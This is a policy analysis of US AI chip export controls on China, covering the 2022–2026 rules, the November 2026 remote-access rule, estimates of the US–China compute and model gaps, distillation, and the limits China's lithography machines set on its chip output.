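# What the United States Should Do with the Time That Chip Export Controls Buy

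## What the controls restrict and why they buy time

Export controls require a company to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most capable artificial-intelligence chips and to the machines that make them. The controls have an effect because companies train and run the leading AI models on many thousands of specialised chips at once, and only a few firms, in the United States and in countries friendly to it, can make those chips. But Chinese firms are building their own supply, and some have found ways round the rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary of the December 2024 rules, accordingly describes them as "aimed at delaying" China's progress in advanced AI. The value of such a delay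 depends on how long it lasts, what could end it and what Washington does in the meantime.

### The chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first built to draw images for video games. "Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. People in the field often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips, a 2022 design by the American company Nvidia, that would supply the same power.

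Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms in factories called fabs. The foundry for the most advanced AI chips is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan.

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern, deposit new material and check for faults. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these rounds. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines, so the newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. A fab with only DUV machines can still make some AI chips by splitting one fine pattern over several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each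 extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the fab gets fewer working chips per disc.

The processor also needs data as fast as it can work on it, and an AI chip with ordinary memory spends much of its time waiting for it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data fast enough because the manufacturer stacks memory chips on top of one another and a packaging plant sets the stack right beside the processor.

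At each of these steps the market has shrunk to a few suppliers, mostly because of cost and accumulated skill. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the market for machines used in the other steps. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, each generation is harder than the last, and firms that fall behind tend to give up. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, and ASML's Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer has to catch up with several companies that have each spent decades on a different specialty.

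### How American law reaches goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which goods stay inside a foreign country but change hands or change use.

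Rules that covered only American-made goods would not bind a Taiwanese foundry, so BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to foreign-made items produced with American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the decisive step to 2020, when BIS applied the rule to any firm that used American tools to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. Practically every advanced fab uses some American machines or design software, so the rule now reaches practically every advanced chip.

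US export controls have less power over companies that could replace their American parts. US officials therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align those countries' controls on chip-making equipment with US controls, though the Congressional Research Service notes that differences remain.

BIS decides licence applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban. BIS can change the policy without changing the list of goods, which is one reason the practical strictness of the controls has varied more than their text.

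### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, BIS mostly restricted particular Chinese companies by adding them to a blacklist called the Entity List. On 7 October 2022, it issued a rule that instead restricted technologies, including advanced chips, computers that contain them and chip-making equipment, as described in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that fell just below the limits. For one of these, the H800, it cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used H800s for its language model.

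In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It began to judge chips by their total processing performance and their performance per unit of chip area, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip. It also widened the controls on equipment, because it aimed to restrict China's ability "to both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture" them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory.

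In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) imposed controls on HBM and extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment. BIS also added 140 Chinese entities to its blacklist.

In its last days the Biden administration issued two more rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging firms new checks to run on the chips they handle. The more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It would have exempted eighteen close partners, capped how much compute each company could import in most of the world, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and others. The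 rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told its officials not to apply it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls stayed in place and that BIS warned data centres against training models for Chinese firms where the models could serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. BIS later loosened other restrictions. In July it dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, and in August it approved sales of the H20. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for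 certain chips with case-by-case review.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips through remote access, which means paying to use chips in someone else's data centre. This was simpler than smuggling them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the earlier rules required licences for advanced chips sent to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. The rules did not clearly stop a data centre in Malaysia, which was not among the 40, from buying chips and leasing them to a customer in Beijing.

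The business was large. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He put Malaysia's additions to data-centre capacity at about three gigawatts over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. These are spoken estimates, and by his account not all of that capacity served Chinese firms.

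BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its central provision requires anyone who ships advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

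TPP multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, cross the threshold, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice that much computing power in a year without a licence. BIS counts the compute available to the restricted companies, regardless of the building's size, and adds together sites that operators have networked to work as one.

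"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the seller is presumed to have known. Sellers must therefore check who their customers' customers are and who owns them. The duty also applies after the sale, so an operator that begins to serve restricted companies above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Operators that were already doing so before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". One exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social networks do, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

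The rule also requires a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in China and other listed countries to have advanced chips made at foundries abroad (National Law Review, 2026), and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

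The rule still has gaps. It applies to chips that have left the United States, so its terms do not stop a Chinese company from renting compute in Virginia. A customer could apparently also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be poorly suited to training a large model, which requires constant communication between chips, but they could run an existing one.

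#### The dispute over the statute

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over items that cross borders or change hands, and renting out a computer sends no item to the customer. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS itself said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that computing capacity offered over a network falls outside the regulations. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, which makes it awkward for the agency to claim that it already had that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill had not become law by 18 November and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

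BIS responds that it regulates the chip and its use, not the service. It argues that an operator that starts serving restricted companies puts its chips to a new end use, which is an in-country transfer that the regulations already cover. Since October 2023, BIS rules have also required a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. More boldly, BIS now maintains that those words always included a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute, and it has invited companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

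The data-centre provision looks most open to legal challenge where it requires a foreign operator to get a licence to keep serving customers with chips that it already lawfully owns. That is much closer to regulating a service, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would exempt the operator from. The other half of the provision, which makes a licence for a new shipment depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, resembles controls that BIS has run for a long time.

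Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its November form on 3 December. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards.

### Why controls of this kind delay and do not prevent

A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips it wants can make them, smuggle them, rent them or do without. The controls work by forcing it to choose among these options, all of which have drawbacks.

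China's official strategy is to make its own chips. The Congressional Research Service dates the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 to a 2014 government policy, eight years before the first broad American rule. That counts against the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-reliance. The controls may well have strengthened it, since a firm that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and that revenue funds the next Ascend. Chinese fabs can also use equipment they bought before the rules tightened or can still buy. In September 2025, for example, Changxin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's HBM effort, was not on the Entity List.

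Smuggling persists partly because exporters are held responsible only for what they knew, and partly because BIS has trouble inspecting buyers inside China. Courts and agencies have established less about smuggling than the headlines suggest. For example, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), House Democrats were seeking records in November 2026 on a Singapore chip investigation involving Nvidia, but a request for records does not prove that chips were diverted.

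The new rule has made renting chips harder since 19 November, though only in the cases it covers. Developers who do without the restricted chips must use weaker ones for longer or find methods that need fewer chips. DeepSeek's work on the H800 shows how far a capable team can get that way, although the H800 was a strong chip that Nvidia sold lawfully at the time.

A shortage of chips delays Chinese firms by an amount of time that depends on how fast each side's compute grows. Suppose that American firms have eight times as much compute as Chinese firms and that both stocks double every year. Chinese firms reach today's American level in three years, because three doublings multiply their stock by eight, and they stay three years behind as long as both sides keep that pace. Now suppose that the Chinese stock triples each year while the American one still doubles. The ratio of American to Chinese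 compute then shrinks by a third every year. It falls below two after about three and a half years, and the stocks are equal after a little more than five.

The example separates two things that "buying time" can mean. The first is the lag, which is how much later the Chinese reach a given level than the Americans. The second is how long that lag lasts. This is the window, the period in which export controls leave the United States and its allies with far more compute than China. The window has no sharp end, because "far more" has no agreed value and the ratio can shrink for years before anyone agrees that it has stopped mattering. The controls account for only part of the window, since American companies would probably outspend their Chinese rivals on data centres under any rules.

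Two measures track the American lead over China in AI. The compute gap is the ratio of the compute available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms, and the model gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The model gap can narrow while the compute gap stays the same, because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This shortcut, called distillation, copies part of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

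## How large the lead is in chips, computing power and models

In late 2026, analysts put the United States fifty times, about ten times, or six months ahead of China in AI. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first compares the total computing power of the chips that American and Chinese companies produce in a year. The second is an estimate of the gap in compute, and the third is an estimate of the gap in models. People often quote one of these figures to answer a question that calls for another.

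### What each side makes

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates American output in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, a unit like the H100-equivalent but based on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. It expects only 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, cited both figures in testimony in June 2026. On these estimates, American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. "American" here has to mean chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

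Analysts reach such figures by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. Performance is easier to estimate because companies publish specifications, and Feith puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. The number of chips is harder to estimate because outsiders can only guess how many working chips Huawei gets from SMIC, the state-backed Chinese foundry that makes them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), therefore used deliberately high numbers of 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would have equalled only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2 per cent by 2027. Because these assumptions favour China, the finding that Huawei is far behind is more reliable than one based on a best guess.

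Other Chinese firms also supply AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts expected output for 2026 at 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about a million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon, a smaller designer. Even if adding these other firms doubled IFP's highest figure for Huawei, the American side would still make more than twenty times as much. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk, puts the ratio of the American side to the Chinese side at about 50.

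### What each side can use

The compute gap is smaller than the production gap because Chinese firms get much of their compute from American-designed chips and still use chips they bought in earlier years. Analysts usually estimate China's stock by adding up chips that firms bought lawfully, smuggled chips, Chinese-designed chips and chips rented abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

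The conversion into H100-equivalents uses only the number of operations a chip can perform each second. It ignores memory and software, so it can overstate or understate how much useful work a chip does. A chip with immature software does less than its rating suggests. Nvidia's H20, which has modest processing power but fast memory, does more than its rating suggests when it runs a trained model.

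A companion ChinaTalk article, published the next day under the same title, started from the amount of computing work instead of a count of chips. Its author estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100s running constantly. Chips that serve users often sit idle, so the author divided by a utilisation rate of 55 per cent, which gave 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. Finally, the author assumed that only a fifth of all installed chips are in use at any moment, which multiplied the total by five, to 2.8 million.

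The match is striking because the two authors had not shared their numbers beforehand, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks. The second author thinks the share of chips at work could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. The estimate is 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

Aqib Zakaria, who had made the supply-side estimate, gave newer figures on ChinaTalk in October 2026. He estimated that China had roughly one million H100-equivalents in Chinese-designed chips, that Chinese firms had remote access to almost another million in Southeast Asia, and that the United States had upwards of thirty million. He also called everyone's numbers "hazy". His figures put the American lead at about 15 to 1, but they leave out the Nvidia chips inside China, both lawfully imported and smuggled.

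IFP's model includes those chips and estimates the Chinese total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news item relaying the *South China Morning Post*'s account of the study. The American total of thirty million is about 6.5 times as large.

IFP's best-known figure, however, is 16. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, describes it as the ratio between the top American labs and the Chinese labs, counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ServerNews and 80,000 Hours both present it as a comparison of the two countries. That reading fits the other numbers much less well, because 16 times 4.6 million would be 74 million, more than twice Zakaria's American total.

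An older estimate gives a much lower ratio, partly because it counts chips rather than computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, or about three to one. Harithas counted all chips equally, regardless of performance, and left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds. He noted that the gap in computing power was larger. Estimates for late 2026 that account for performance put the US lead in computing power at 6 to 16 times, depending mostly on whether they compare countries or leading labs.

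### Rented and smuggled chips

Much of China's computing power comes from leakage, meaning controlled compute that reaches Chinese firms through smuggling, remote access or loopholes. Remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to IFP figures in an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times reprinted in December 2026.

The smuggled share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used indictments and press investigations to find evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China by the end of 2025. That is close to a minimum, because much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls the median roughly a third of China's compute, well above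 IFP's fifth, but its total appears to cover only chips that Chinese firms own. Excluding rented chips from IFP's total as well raises IFP's smuggled share to about 27 per cent.

How Chinese firms use rented compute matters more than its share of the national total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In April the same publication had put the rented share of all compute at more than a third, so these estimates are still changing considerably. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according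 to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Renting inside the United States is harder to see. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 per cent to China's compute.

These proportions matter because Washington has different degrees of control over each kind of chip. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, said on the October podcast that American authorities can cut off rented compute at any time, lose control of chips once they are exported, and have very little control over chips that China makes for itself. On IFP's figures, nearly a quarter of Chinese compute depends on continued access to data centres that others own.

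### Turning a ratio into years

When stocks double every year, an eightfold gap is worth three years, as in the earlier example. For any ratio *R* and any yearly growth factor *g*, the lag *t* in years is

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If *g* is 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a 12-fold gap amounts to a lead of 2.48 / 0.92, or about 2.7 years, and a 3-fold gap to about 1.2 years. Cutting the gap to a quarter of its size therefore shortens the lead by only a little over half.

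ServerNews reports that IFP expects the Chinese stock to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The current growth rate would then be a factor of about 1.9 per year if the two figures are a year apart, and somewhat less if the second refers to the end of 2027. This rate can be used to estimate how long Chinese firms would need to reach today's American stock, but the American stock will have grown by then.

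| Ratio | What it describes | Years at *g* = 2.5 | Years at *g* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chips counted singly, end of 2025 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 6.5 | National stocks, late 2026 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 12 | Illustration | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 16 | Leading labs, late 2026 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The faster compute grows, the less time a given ratio represents. The table also suggests that the dispute over the right ratio has a limited effect on the estimated lead in years, because that lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Raising the ratio from 6.5 to 16 adds between one and one and a half years.

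### How far behind the models are

Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models from test results. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single index of ability. The gap is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and the best Chinese model matching it. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

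This measure is backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap is more useful for planning, but it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute and talent. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace.

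Estimates of the backward-looking gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. When the Chinese lab Zhipu released GLM 5.2 in June 2026, a comparable Western model was about four months old, according to *China is having another AI moment*, an *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times. But Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had found that a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks grew to eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. He suspects that Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

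Estimates also differ because of the date they count from. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's December article adds two months to the American lead to account for this, a figure that is its author's personal estimate. Adding the same two months to the results on private tests gives a gap of 10 to 12 months, while public tests without the correction give about six. Most careful estimates therefore fall between 6 and 12 months, depending on which tests they use and whether they correct for release dates.

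Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But that percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores rise, and the lead has grown since. In late November the best public American model scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Only part of that gap reflects better American models, because the firm had recently changed its tests in ways that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

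### Why so much compute buys so few months

On the figures above, 16 times the compute is worth three or four years of growth in chips. IFP estimates that it should be worth only about 13 months of progress in models, based on how ability has risen with compute in the past. In the formula, a ratio of 16 amounts to 13 months if *g* is about 13 a year. This rate is probably so high because developers also find better algorithms and devote a growing share of their chips to each model. A year of progress at the frontier therefore reflects far more than a year's growth in chips, so a given shortage of chips puts a developer fewer months behind than chip growth alone would suggest.

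The observed gap is about half of those 13 months, and IFP attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That comparison is consistent with the figures because halving the time corresponds to taking the square root of the ratio, which reduces a 16-fold disadvantage to a 4-fold one.

Distillation helps because American firms now teach their models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times, reports that this takes more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that trains on the finished model's answers skips most of the trial and error. In an experiment by DeepSeek, 800,000 examples from its own strongest model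 raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation works, though the teacher model was also Chinese. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Analysts disagree about how much those messages contributed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that they help a lab get started on reasoning but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks most distillation is routine data processing and finds the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because the distillers are its competitors. IFP calibrated its estimate on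 a small amount of evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments.

Beren and IFP disagree less than they appear to. Beren objects to the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow sharply without American models, while IFP's estimate implies only that Chinese labs would follow much the same path about half a year later.

Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways round. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the model gap should widen noticeably in 2027. The remote-access rule took effect at about the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to slow interim releases first, and the loss of rented compute to affect the large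 training runs behind flagship models later.

Besides using distillation, labs that trail the leaders can learn from published papers, from researchers who change employers and from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers also save money. According to ChinaTalk's December article, the specialised datasets and practice environments that leading labs pay a premium for often sell for much less a few months later.

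Concentrating chips also helps, because the compute that one developer can put into one model matters more than the national total. Harithas argued that China could gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs while remaining far behind overall. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a case in which China holds 15 per cent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10 per cent of the world's total, into a single project. The leading American project would have 15 to 20 per cent, at most twice as much. China's small total limits this strategy. *The Economist* wrote in October that each of America's technology giants has more compute than all its Chinese competitors combined. And in late 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and several smaller labs were still competing for chips instead of pooling them.

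Lennart Heim's 2025 article *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many or sell them widely. Heim also writes that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies from TSMC, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million H100s, and that Chinese firms bought several years' supply of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips and could keep training in China when others went abroad. Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls, but they have to support training runs that keep growing while the stockpiles do not.

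### Which gap sets the budget

Most proposals for using the time that export controls buy depend on the lead in models. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their companies lead. If American labs paused for a year because they were three years ahead in chips, but they were only nine months ahead in models, Chinese labs would take the lead before the pause ended. The lead in models also limits the time available for defence. Once an American model can find serious software flaws, defenders have until a comparable Chinese model appears to repair them, whatever the American lead in chips.

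Building factories is the main exception, since it depends on the gap in production and takes years in any case. The compute gap matters even when two models are equally good. A Chinese lab that has distilled or stolen an American model still needs chips to run it, and with fewer chips it can serve fewer users and run fewer copies.

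## What could close the window, and when

Chinese firms can narrow the compute gap with chips from Chinese fabs, smuggled or rented chips, or chips that Washington allows them to buy. The gap would also narrow if American firms stopped receiving chips, which a blockade or war around Taiwan could cause with little warning. A change in licensing policy could change the gap within a year, but China's own chip industry is more likely to match American supply in the 2030s than earlier.

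### How many chips China can make

SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors on a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC brought to market in 2018. Huawei's supply depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and published estimates of SMIC's yield differ widely. Heffernan's commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 26 per cent for SMIC and 90 per cent for TSMC. The consultancy SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density at only about twice that of TSMC's comparable processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker*.

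These estimates are hard to reconcile. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. For chips of equal size, a fall from 90 to 26 per cent takes about thirteen times as many defects. Doubling the defects lowers a yield of 90 per cent only to 81. SMIC would get three times as many working chips from a wafer at 81 per cent as at 26, so forecasts of Chinese output inherit a large uncertainty from this one number.

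Memory may be the tighter limit. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has begun to make HBM3, which South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, a December 2026 *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times. Heffernan mentions small-scale production of the next generation, HBM3E, and cites Epoch AI's view that memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's production. If so, better yields at SMIC will not give Huawei many more finished chips unless CXMT also improves or Huawei has more foreign memory in stock than outsiders think.

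*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026) reported in May that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and had a 5-nanometre process in pilot production. The December article describes SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow, mainly because it struggles to obtain advanced tools. It also cites a UBS forecast that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That share of the Chinese market would rise even with flat Chinese production if imports fell, so it is weak evidence about the compute gap.

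### The ceiling set by lithography machines

Chinese firms will probably learn to make most other chip-making equipment before they can make good lithography machines. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, two former US officials now at the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a think tank, therefore estimated in September 2026 what China could produce if lithography were its only limit. The arithmetic behind a ceiling of this kind is simple:

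chips per year = machines × (exposures per machine ÷ exposures per wafer) × working chips per wafer.

A machine can make only so many exposures in a year, and multi-patterning uses them up quickly.

Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, between 2012 and early 2026. This is the study's count, as given in its fullest press account, Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. About 270 of the machines were one model, the NXT:1980i, which can make the 7-nanometre processors and some of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's chips. Another 28 were newer models, and about 45 were older. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and does not subtract machines that fabs have retired or resold.

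Chinese fabs bought most of their NXT:1980i machines after the Dutch government began to require licences for more advanced immersion models in September 2023. They bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than 13 billion dollars. The Netherlands added the NXT:1980i to its licensing list in September 2024 but still approves sales case by case.

Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* checked these numbers against ASML's accounts but could not reconstruct them, because ASML does not publish sales by model and country. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so the CTS figures imply that about 70 per cent of them went to Chinese-owned fabs. That share is high but possible, because China also bought unusually many ASML machines of all kinds in those years.

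Brown told ChinaTalk in October that China cannot match American AI chip production through 2035 with the existing machines. Even if Chinese fabs moved every machine to advanced lines and made only AI chips, he said, they would produce about a tenth of the American total.

A rough check against published figures suggests that the tenth describes the later years. By the study's estimate, one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped fab can support production of more than 100,000 chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 270 machines of that model could support at least 27 million. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire rates the 910C slightly below an H100 on paper. IFP's estimate of American output in 2026, 6.89 million B300-equivalents, is about 23 million H100-equivalents by total processing performance. If Chinese fabs had everything else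 they needed and used the existing machines only for AI, those machines could therefore support output close to American output in 2026.

The ceiling falls to a tenth if American output grows tenfold while the Chinese fleet stays the same size. Growth of about 30 per cent a year would be enough to do this by 2035. The ceiling could also be lower today than calculated here, if the figure of 100,000 chips per machine excludes the exposures needed to make memory. In either case, the finding depends on continued American growth as well as on the physics of lithography.

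Chinese fabs are far below this ceiling. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is at most 160,000 B300-equivalents (about 540,000 H100-equivalents), around 2 per cent of what the machines could support. Yields, memory, other equipment and demand for phone and car chips currently limit Chinese AI chip production. Stopping further imports would therefore have little effect on Chinese output in the next year or two. The effect would come later, once Chinese firms had solved the other problems.

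If imports continued at 90 machines a year for ten years, China would have about 1,200 capable machines instead of about 300. That alone would raise China's output from a tenth of America's to about four-tenths. To get close to parity, Brown's scenarios also assume that American production levels off, Chinese production accelerates, and Beijing gives AI chips priority over everything else. He presents parity in ten years as possible but doesn't claim it is likely.

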